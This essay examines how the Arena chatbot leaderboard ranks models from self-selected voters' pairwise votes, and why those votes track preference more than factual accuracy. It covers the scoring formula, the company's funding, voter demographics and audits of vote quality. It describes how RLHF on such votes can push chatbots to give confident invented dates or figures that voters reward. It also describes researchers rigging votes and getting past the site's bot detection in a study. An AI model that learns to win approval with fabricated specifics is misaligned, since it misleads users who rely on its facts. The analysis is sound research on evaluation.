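# Crowd-voted chatbot leaderboards and the factual judgments of their self-selected voters

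## How a crowd-voted leaderboard turns votes into a ranking

Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two chatbots without knowing which chatbots wrote them, and votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the accumulated votes into a score for each chatbot, and the site ranks the chatbots by score. The site opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026. Its builders set out the design in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which already described the leaderboard as one of the most referenced in the field.

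Most tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Chiang and colleagues saw several weaknesses in this approach. The questions leak into the text on which developers train their models, so a high score may reflect memory. They are also narrower than what people ask chatbots, and for many real requests nobody can write an answer key. A benchmark can show that a model has the date of a treaty wrong, but it is little help in judging which of two wedding speeches is better. Arena's builders wanted a test that could also cover requests like the speeches, so they dropped the answer key and let users choose the better response. Users therefore also judge answers to factual questions, such as the date of a treaty.

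### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. (It is not, though many people believe it is.) The site sends the question to two models and shows their answers side by side. The user can vote for one answer, which counts as a decisive vote, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". A user who cannot choose yet can continue the conversation with both models and vote later. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

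The site has no preset prompts. Chiang and colleagues had users write their own, partly to keep them interested and partly to collect the kinds of requests chatbots get in ordinary use. They also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mentioned a model or company name, since a voter who knows that one answer comes from GPT-4 is no longer judging blind. In their data, which ran to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters voted after one question and one pair of answers.

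The voters are unpaid, which LMArena, as the company then called itself, presented as a strength in its account of how the site works. It said that unpaid voters take part out of real interest, on prompts they care about, and that some are experts whom no data-labelling firm could hire. The argument has some merit, since a paid rater working through other people's questions has little reason to care about them. But voters who care about a question may not know the answer, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't. Such a voter can tell which reply is clearer, friendlier or more complete, but would have to look up the answer to tell which is correct.

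The voting interface lets voters decide what makes one answer better than another. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting because they thought it too difficult to hold so many different people to one grading standard. With pairwise voting, a user only needs to pick the better of two answers. One person in the Great Wall battle may check the answers in another tab. Another may vote for the answer that matches what a teacher once said, and a third for the one with the tidier layout. The data from a battle consist of the conversation and the vote, so they don't show which of these methods a voter used.

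### From votes to scores

To turn battles into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against one another. It assigns each chatbot a single number for its strength, ξ (the Greek letter xi), and assumes that the chance of one chatbot beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

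If the two strengths are equal, the exponent is zero and each side has a 50% chance of winning. As A's strength rises above B's, A's chance approaches 100% without reaching it. The computer finds the strengths that make the votes already cast most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so adding the same number to every strength changes none of them, and the statistician has to choose a fixed point for the scale.

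Raw strengths are small, awkward numbers, so the leaderboard shows them on a scale familiar from chess. An Arena score *R* is the strength multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, plus a constant that sets the general level. In these units the formula becomes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Say that A and B meet in 1,000 battles with decisive votes, and A wins 640 of them. A's odds are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.575, which is the difference in strength, and 0.575 times 173.7 gives a gap of 100 points. Other gaps convert in the same way:

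| Gap in Arena score | Expected win rate of the higher-scored model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% (ten-to-one odds) |

Voters can therefore prefer the lower-ranked model's answer quite often even when the gap on the leaderboard looks large. With a 100-point gap, they prefer it in more than a third of decisive votes.

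The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This relies on an assumption about people's tastes that can fail. For example, A might be better than C at programming but worse at history, in which case A's single score is an average that depends on what users happened to ask. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that real votes may not follow the formula, and chose a method of computing error margins that remains valid in large samples when they don't.

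Chiang and colleagues designed the site's pairing rule to favour pairs of models for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. They weight each vote to correct for how often its pair comes up, then compute a margin of error around every score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins lie wholly above its own, so close competitors can share a rank.

More votes shrink those margins. With 1,000 votes and a 64% win rate, the true gap between A and B plausibly lies anywhere from about 78 to 123 points. With 100,000 votes, the range narrows to roughly 98 to 102. But the added certainty is only about how often people prefer A. The formula counts each decisive vote as a one or a zero and has no term for truth, so a vote for the answer that says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon counts as much as a vote for the answer that does not. If most voters share the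 mistake, a larger crowd will only establish their preference for it more precisely.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a safeguard against bad voters, but it has the same limit. It compares a new user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags the user if the pattern is too improbable. This could expose someone who votes for one company's model in every battle, but not an error that most voters make, because their votes are the standard of comparison.

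Accuracy can still affect the ranking, but only through the voters. Suppose one version of a chatbot tends to invent a figure when it has none, and another tends to admit that it does not know. In 90 of every 100 battles between them, this difference does not show, and the votes split evenly. In the other ten, voters choose the invented figure eight times. The first version then wins 53 of every 100 battles, which gives it a lead of about 21 rating points. If voters had instead recognized the invention and chosen the other answer in eight of those ten battles, the second version would lead by the same amount.

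LMArena wrote that its main leaderboard is meant to show "which AI models people genuinely prefer", and the company has since built a separate ranking for factuality, the share of an answer's checkable claims that are true. Readers misread the main leaderboard when they treat first place as evidence that a model is the most reliable source of facts.

### From student project to company

Arena collected its first votes in April 2023 as a project of Berkeley students and researchers within LMSYS, a research collective. It moved to its own web address in September 2024, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described as a step towards independence. The founders announced a company in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and LMArena's own announcement admitted that it had not fully worked out a business model. Investors put in $100 million the following month. PYMNTS's *Chatbot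 Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) gave the valuation as $600 million, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. In September 2025 the company began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other firms. On 6 January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and on 28 January, by the date on the Arena blog, it took its present name. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million by the end of June. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, noted that customers pay for what they consume, so the income is not recurring in the way a subscription is. In October 2026 the investment news site HedgeCo.Net reported a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in *AI Evaluation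 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena sells evaluations to some of the laboratories it ranks. Its January announcement lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as users. This is an obvious conflict of interest, which the founders anticipated. When they started the company, they promised that the leaderboard would never favour any provider, and argued that the business could not survive a loss of trust. That argument is reasonable, but it only addresses favouritism between companies. Even with an impartial ranking, the arrangement could still affect how truthful the models are, because customers pay to learn how Arena's users respond to their models and, by the company's own account, use what they learn to improve them.

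### How votes reach the models

A developer can use the votes to choose which model to release, without doing any training. Since March 2024, Arena has tested unreleased models for their makers, some of them under codenames, and LMArena said that this helps companies learn what to release to the public. A laboratory with several candidate versions of a chatbot can enter them, compare their scores and release the one that scores highest. LMArena said that a provider might learn which phrasing sounds more helpful, which piece of code users prefer and "what tone feels more human". These are only examples, but a reader can judge phrasing and tone on sight, which is often not true of accuracy.

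Training goes further than this kind of selection, which only picks among existing versions, because it changes how a model answers. It uses preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person preferred, and every decisive vote on Arena produces one such record. Chiang and colleagues promised to publish more than 100,000 votes, and LMArena later said that it shares a percentage of its data with model providers to help them improve their models. Customers of the paid service also get samples of the feedback behind their results, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a way to verify the numbers.

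Developers commonly use preference data to train a reward model, which is a second model whose job is to predict which answer people will prefer. It takes in a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and puts out a number, *r*. The usual training method adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers in the data get higher numbers than the rejected ones, using a formula that should look familiar:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_2) - r(x,\,y_1)}}$$

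A reward model also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but applies it to answers instead of chatbots. The leaderboard gives each chatbot one strength that summarises all its battles, while a reward model scores each answer separately. It can score answers that no person has read, which makes it useful for training.

The training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot answers a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. In some versions, human raters score them directly. The training program then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot, because without it the chatbot can drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. The chatbot learns to produce answers that people have tended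 to prefer, or that a model of their preferences predicts they would.

Here too, accuracy affects the result only through the people who made the choices. If they checked dates and rejected the wrong ones, the reward model can learn to score wrong dates lower, at least where it has some way to detect them. If they did not check but preferred answers with exact dates, it can learn to score exact dates higher, and RLHF will then push the chatbot to give a date whether or not it has a basis for one.

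It is hard to tell how much Arena's votes have shaped any given chatbot. Laboratories also buy judgments from paid raters, collect feedback from their own users, and train on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The fact that Arena shares data with a company does not show how much of it the company used, or for what. Arena is open about wanting its votes to shape chatbots. In his message of thanks for the first $100 million, Angelopoulos told the site's users that by voting they were "guiding AI towards your values".

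In many battles this guidance is harmless or even helpful, because the answer people prefer is also the more accurate one, so a model that learns to win votes also learns to be right. The Great Wall battle may go differently. The user, who chose to take part and doesn't have to explain their vote, is choosing between a true but mildly disappointing answer and a false one that matches what they have always heard. When the more likeable answer and the more accurate one differ, which wins the vote, and what does a model learn from the result?

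## Who the voters are, and how their standards shifted

Which answer wins the Great Wall battle depends partly on who votes, and there is little public information about Arena's voters. The most complete source is a log of votes that LMSYS released in August 2024 so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses part of this log to study how verdicts changed over time. That part covers 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024 and contains 1,795,852 blind battles from 491,867 voter identifiers.

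An identifier is a scrambled version of the network address a vote came from, so it does not always correspond to one person. Students on one university network can look like a single voter, and someone who votes from home and from the office can look like two. On average, each identifier cast fewer than four votes. Chen and colleagues did most of their work on the 1,260,967 votes that compared models whose versions never changed. Among these, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, and the 6% that the researchers could follow for at least a month cast 29%.

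People who vote many times can make the leaderboard's margins of error too small. Chiang and colleagues computed those margins from individual votes without accounting for who cast them. Sixty votes from one person are weaker evidence about the crowd than one vote each from sixty people, because they all reflect the same person's tastes and perhaps mistaken beliefs.

### What is known about the voters

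In 2024 Chiang and colleagues wrote that they expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest models. They offered this as a caution about their data and gave no survey to support it. They reported that, as of January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%.

In Chen and colleagues' sample from the longer log, where 92% of the votes date from 2024, English accounted for 57%, Chinese for 11% and Russian for 9%. The two counts cover different sets of battles, but the 20-point drop in English's share suggests that the crowd changed as the site grew. Language is a poor guide to nationality, since many people write to chatbots in English as a second language.

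The company later claimed 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Many of those users may never vote, because the site also lets people chat with a model without comparing it to another. In early 2024, when more than a million people had visited the site, the founders had counted about 90,000 voters.

The log has no field for a voter's country, age, sex, education or occupation, and the founders' paper has no figures on them either. Nobody can tell from public information how many of the people who voted on medical answers had any medical training, or whether most voters were students.

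### Why a bigger crowd does not correct a skewed one

Arena's voters select themselves twice. They decide to visit the site and vote, and then they decide what to ask.

Differences in who chooses to vote can change which model ranks first. Suppose enthusiasts make up a tenth of all chatbot users and prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. Across all users, A wins 47.5% of comparisons, so B is slightly ahead. But if enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes on the voting site, A wins 65% of comparisons there. In Arena scores, A leads by about 108 points on the site, while B would lead by about 17 among all users.

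A million votes would narrow the margin of error around A's 65% to about a tenth of a percentage point, but would bring the estimate no closer to the true figure of 47.5%. The reason is visible in the formula for the average squared error of such an estimate, if each vote is an independent draw:

$$\text{average squared error} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p - P)^2$$

Here *p* is the share of the site's votes that go to A, *P* is the share A would get among all users, and *n* is the number of votes. More votes shrink the first term towards zero, but the second term, the selection bias, does not contain *n*. So in the example the typical error is 17.6 percentage points with a thousand votes and 17.5 with a million.

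Pollsters usually deal with this problem by weighting. An analyst who knew which votes came from enthusiasts could count each of those for less and everyone else's for more, and in this example would recover the 47.5%. Arena's public log doesn't record which voters are enthusiasts, so analysts can't use it to weight votes this way. Even with that information, weighting would rest on the assumption that ordinary users who vote have the same tastes as those who don't.

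Voters' choice of prompts can also skew the ranking, even when their tastes are typical. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics and found that the largest held only about 1% of them, which they took as a sign of variety. They then took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. The two models would be almost 600 points apart if voters asked only for Python games, but about 23 points apart if they asked only for film recommendations.

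These samples are small and the judge was a chatbot, so the exact gaps mean little, but they show how much a score can depend on what people choose to ask. For factual accuracy, it also matters how many voters ask factual questions and whether they test the chatbots on things they already know.

Self-selection distorts Arena's ranking only to the extent that voters' tastes differ from the wider public's. If enthusiasts and everyone else in the example had preferred A equally often, the mix of voters would have made no difference. The log doesn't show how far tastes differ between groups, but it can show whether the same voters' judgments change over time.

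### Unchanged models, harsher votes

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues looked only at models that did not change. They included 33 dated releases that companies present as fixed and 73 models with a single downloadable version. They excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that a company could reassign to a different model. This left 2,231 pairs of unchanged models.

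Their main measure was the share of votes for "both are bad". They fitted this equation to the votes:

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months} + \text{error}$$

BothBad is one if the voter rejected both answers and zero otherwise. Each pair of models has its own constant, α, which accounts for how good or bad the two models are, so β is the monthly change in the rejection rate for the same pair.

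The rejection rate rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. A simpler check also found a rise. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

To test whether stricter voters had simply replaced more lenient ones, Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves over time. Among the 24,508 identifiers they could follow for at least a month, the rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points, though this rests on just 11,642 votes. Newcomers' first recorded votes also became more likely to be "both are bad", by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They had presumably picked up their expectations elsewhere.

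The most obvious rival explanation is that prompts became harder. The log contains no prompt text, so the researchers relied on labels for language, code, mathematics and difficulty, some of which a language model had assigned. Adjusting for these labels barely changed the estimate, to 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts with a single question it was 1.30. To check for changes in how the models ran, the researchers looked at models whose answers stayed about the same length and found a rise of 1.16 points. Within the periods between changes to the voting page, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 2.61, depending on how many changes they counted. These results support the direction of the shift well but leave its size less certain.

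Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to improving chatbots, saying that people get used to better answers and judge old models against them. The shift seems to be gradual, since voters were no harsher straight after a battle with a strong model. Voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though an average model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. But average model quality rose at an almost steady rate, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same period.

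While voters rejected more answers, their choices between models held steady, at least in 2024. When they picked a winner between two models whose ratings differed by at least 20 points, they chose the stronger one about two-thirds of the time. From January to August 2024, the estimated trend in that share was zero, and the plausible range for the total change was between a 1.9-point fall and a 1.9-point rise. The rejection rate rose by about 14 points over the same period. But in 2023 the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, before levelling off near the end of the year.

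The flat line shows that voters' tastes were stable, since voters in August mostly liked the same models as voters in January. It doesn't show that they judge quality or accuracy reliably, because the "stronger" model in each pair is the one with the higher Bradley-Terry rating, which is calculated from the votes. The line would have been just as flat if both groups had preferred a model that invents statistics. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with ratings from alternate weeks, applied to the votes of the other weeks, and the trend stayed close to zero. This rules out an effect of using the same vote twice, but the ratings still come from votes.

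The rise in "both are bad" is harder to interpret. According to the researchers, a voter rejects both answers when neither meets some minimum standard. Rejections can increase because the standard has risen or because the voter reads more closely and finds more faults, and the two look the same in the log. Closer reading might include looking up facts. If both answers in the Great Wall battle repeat the myth, "both are bad" is the right vote, but people can vote the same way because two accurate answers bored them. The researchers suggest testing voters on answers with known flaws, which would help separate the two explanations.

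The shift matters for training as well as ranking. A developer who pools 2023 and 2024 judgments of which answers are acceptable mixes two standards. Choices between two answers were more stable, at least during 2024. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons as a reference. They used other pairs to estimate the monthly shift and subtracted it from each of eighteen models' results, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

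### Panels whose members are known

Researchers on three other projects knew more about the people whose votes or ratings they collected. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research. In late 2023 they talked to 21 models and scored the answers. Prolific later ran its own, larger project, HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared pairs drawn from 28 models, on topics they chose themselves. The researchers then weighted the results to match census figures.

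The third project, SEAL Showdown, is a leaderboard from Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. Its voters come from the company's network of contributors, who can use many chatbots for free and are sometimes asked to compare two answers. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), a Scale product manager said that taking part is voluntary and unpaid.

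| Voter's background | Arena's 2023–24 log | PRISM | HUMAINE | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Not recorded | Known | United States or Britain | Known |
| Age | Not recorded | Known | Known | Known |
| Sex or gender | Not recorded | Known | Not analysed | Not reported |
| Education | Not recorded | Known | Not analysed | Known |
| Occupation | Not recorded | Employment status only | Not analysed | Known |

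These voters also volunteered, and some groups of them are far from typical. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the median Showdown user is 31, and 88.6% have a college education or are in college. The votes are at least spread across many users, since 95.3% of battles came from users who had taken part in fewer than 20.

Age made the largest difference in HUMAINE. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group to its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better with older users.

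Some of this reordering is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But the pattern for Gemini has some outside support. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, reported that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, while Gemini was level with ChatGPT and Claude among those over 50.

Differences by region are harder to establish. Gu found that ChatGPT led in Europe, tied with Claude and Gemini in Africa and Oceania, and tied with Claude alone on the other continents. In PRISM, one small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. But PRISM's regional groups were small, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people varied a great deal, so these shifts are weaker evidence of regional differences than their size suggests.

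Kirk and colleagues also ran Arena's data through their own ranking method. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and some open models, such as Zephyr, did much better. PRISM's more varied participants may explain part of this, but the tasks also differed. The researchers asked participants to spend two-thirds of their conversations on personal values or controversial subjects, and told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Arena's users ask for more code and practical help. Because the whole setting can affect a ranking, the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the voters.

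The best attempt to separate the effect of the voter from the effect of the prompt concerns occupation. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the medical questions from healthcare workers were highly difficult, while the general public asked more about sleep, exercise and skin complaints. Across 108,176 Showdown prompts with comparisons, knowing a voter's profession helped to predict the vote, even after the researchers allowed for the prompt's topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did. Perhaps the engineers could tell which code would work, but the researchers did not run the code. Broad topics can also hide differences in what people ask, so an engineer's coding question may still be harder than a beginner's.

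Not every taste varies with background. *HumT DumT*, a 2025 study of how human-like chatbots sound, reports no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with chatbots in how PRISM's participants responded to a human-like tone. Scale and Prolific also have a commercial interest in the idea that who votes matters, since both sell access to people. Their evidence that groups differ is still reasonable, especially on age, where two separately recruited crowds showed differences in the same direction, but it doesn't show which groups are right.

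None of the three projects measured whether people picked the more accurate answer. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of several qualities, and factuality was in a group that averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. After each conversation, they rated how well their preferred model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these ratings and the earlier ones, and suggested that the task's design might explain this. In any case, a participant who believed a false answer could rate it as highly factual.

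Weighting a panel by census figures does not help with factual judgments, because it brings the panel closer to the public's misconceptions as well as its preferences.

In HUMAINE, participants named an overall winner and also compared the answers on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", a category that includes reliability. They declared a tie on trust in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. In at least 55% of comparisons, therefore, people chose a winner without rating either model as more trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations give people too little to judge by. Since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, many participants must have preferred one source without finding it more reliable than the other.

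## Two audits that checked the voters' choices

People who find neither source more reliable may still choose the more accurate one. A direct way to test this is to check the answers in past votes and see how often the voters chose well. Arena's founders did this in 2024 and judged the votes to be of decent quality. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, did it in 2025 and disagreed with more than half of the votes it checked.

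### 160 battles and a search engine

Chiang and colleagues drew 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker chatbots, Meta's Llama-2-13b or OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the prompts and answers, without the models' names, to graduate students at Berkeley, whom they called experts. They told the students to check the facts carefully with a search engine or other outside sources, which took three to five minutes per battle on average. Checking all 240,000 votes the site had collected by then would have taken 16,000 hours of work at four minutes each.

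Voters and students agreed in 72.8% to 83.1% of battles, depending on the student and the pair of models. The two students agreed with each other in 89.8% of the Llama battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. The founders attributed most of the disagreement between students to prompts with no single right answer. Voters agreed with students less often than the students agreed with each other, and the founders attributed most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They still concluded that the figures confirmed the "decent quality" of the votes.

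That conclusion is too generous, because high agreement is easy to reach when one model is much stronger. The first student preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 89.4% of the Llama battles. Someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with this student about 89% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the real voters.

Chance alone would produce about the same figure. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of these battles. If their choices had been unrelated to the student's, the two would still have agreed this often:

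$$0.812 \times 0.894 + 0.188 \times 0.106 \approx 0.75$$

This comparison is rough, since the agreement rates seem to leave out some battles, probably ties. But on these figures, the voters' agreement with the first student is hardly evidence that they could tell which individual answers were better. The voters did better in the other comparisons. They agreed with the second student in 77.8% of the Llama battles, against about 73% expected by chance. In the GPT-3.5 battles they agreed with that student 83.1% of the time, more often than the two students agreed with each other.

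The win rates show how the voters' errors affected the scores. Here they are with the Arena score gaps they imply:

| Who judged | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's voters | 81.2% (254 points) | 76.3% (203 points) |
| First student | 89.4% (370 points) | 82.5% (269 points) |
| Second student | 86.9% (329 points) | 89.4% (370 points) |

In both pairings, the voters put the models closer together than either student did. But the students differed from each other by about 100 points on GPT-3.5, more than the voters differed from the first student. With only 160 battles, the voters' 81.2% also has a margin of error of about six percentage points. It is unclear whether the founders checked 160 battles for each pairing or 160 in all. If they checked 80 per pairing, the margin would be nearly nine percentage points.

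### Random errors and shared errors

Carelessness could explain why the voters' gaps were smaller. Say that a careful judge would prefer the stronger model with probability *p*, and that a share *f* of votes, scattered at random, goes to the wrong answer. The stronger model then wins this share of the votes:

$$p' = p(1-f) + (1-p)f = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An error rate *f* of about 10% would lower the first student's 89.4% to the voters' 81.2%. Errors at that rate leave 80% of a model's lead over an even split. A model that deserves to win 64% of its battles wins 61.2%, and its lead in Arena score shrinks from 100 points to 79. A model that deserves to win 55% wins 54%. If careless errors are equally common in every pairing, the models stay in the right order until half the votes are wrong.

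Errors that depend on some feature of the answers can distort a ranking more than random errors do. Suppose the model that deserves 55% of the votes faces a rival whose answer has a neater layout, or something else voters like, in one battle out of five. In those battles, half of the people who should have rejected the rival's answer choose it. Only 5.5% of all votes are wrong, but the better model's share drops to 49.5% and the rival moves ahead. Random errors at twice that rate would have left the better model in front. As with a skewed crowd, collecting more votes doesn't help.

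The founders' audit can't show whether Arena's voters make random errors or share a bias towards something in the other models' answers. GPT-4-Turbo was the stronger model in both pairings, so either would pull its win rate towards 50%. A 10% rate of random errors doesn't explain the agreement rates. If voters had matched the first student's choices except for those errors, they would have agreed with the student about 90% of the time.

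Leaving ties aside, the voters and the student disagreed in roughly 27 of every 100 Llama battles. The win rates imply that the voters chose Llama and the student chose GPT-4-Turbo in about 18 of these, and the reverse in about nine, so many of the disagreements cancelled out. A better test would use models of similar strength, so that voters couldn't do well just by favouring the stronger one, and would record what the wrongly chosen answers had in common.

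### How few votes can change a ranking

Random errors preserve the order of the models only when there are enough votes for the errors to even out. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested a realistic number of votes. They took about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes to represent apathetic visitors, who come for the free chatbots and don't care which button they press.

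With 10% of the votes replaced with random ones, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so only about 5% wrong votes caused these changes. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, which made their places easier to change. Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many of Arena's real voters are apathetic.

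They also considered adversarial voters, such as a developer who votes for the company's own model whenever it appears. The site hides the models' names, but a developer can check how likely the company's model would be to write each word of an answer. For the three test models, this method recognised at least 91% of their answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to them. When such votes made up 10% of the data, all three models rose by at least four places. In October 2024 the researchers sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and got past its bot detection. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the results.

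Zhao and colleagues called a third kind of vote arbitrary, meaning that the voter does their best with a question that has no clear answer. They asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, and gave them written criteria and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their ratings scored between −12 and 27. Such disagreement makes careless voters hard to remove, since a vote that differs from everyone else's may come from someone who thought carefully.

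Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and IBM, tested how much a ranking can depend on a few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, they looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs and far more sets of three. They instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores to confirm the result.

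| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 |
| Arena, text, with a chatbot as judge | 49,938 | 9 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 |
| Arena, questions about images | 29,845 | 28 |
| Arena, chatbots with web search | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

The two votes on the text leaderboard were both losses for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, one to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Removing these votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of a version from January 2024.

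Upsets have this much influence because, in the Bradley-Terry model, each vote pulls on a chatbot's score in proportion to the difference between the result, counted as one or zero, and the predicted chance of winning. The downward pull is 0.5 if a chatbot loses to an equal, and 0.95 if it loses to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time. A careless click in a very uneven battle can therefore distort the score almost twice as much as one in an even battle.

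Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, said in MIT's news article on the study (2026) that many of the influential votes may have been mistakes. In some cases the user chose one answer when the other seemed clearly better. She added that nobody can know whether the person misclicked, wasn't paying attention, or couldn't tell which was better. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, which would let a leaderboard give guesses less weight.

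The result for the text leaderboard is less serious than it sounds, because if two votes can change the leader, the top two models were practically level, and the margins of error already give readers reason not to separate them. Basketball ratings are also fragile, even though there is far less doubt about who won each game. In some cases, however, a model that was alone in first place even after allowing for margins of error lost that position when the researchers removed a small share of votes. They suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because it has expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, but it also has only six models, so its leaders may be further apart.

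The two leading versions of GPT-4 Turbo were also closely related, which makes votes against other models a poor way to compare them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that giving each model a single score misstates the odds when related models meet on Arena. In simulations based on its estimates, about 260 direct votes between two related models gave their win rate to within about three percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however many there were. Correcting for relatedness barely changed Arena's overall order, because most votes compare unrelated models.

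### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI described the second audit in a post titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. It wrote that its team had analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. The company argued that voters reward length, confidence and formatting, and don't check facts.

Surge AI's blog index dates the post to 1 December 2025. In January 2026, a user called jumploops started a thread about it on the technology forum Hacker News, titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. Surge AI has edited the post since. Commenters in the thread quoted a heading, "The Brutal Choice", that is missing from a copy from June 2026. They also quoted an opening that compared Arena to choosing a doctor by popular vote, to which the June copy adds that the public votes after two seconds of listening. Plushcap, a site that lists company blog posts, gives the post's length as 1,585 words,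 about twice that of the June copy, so Surge AI may have cut a lot of it.

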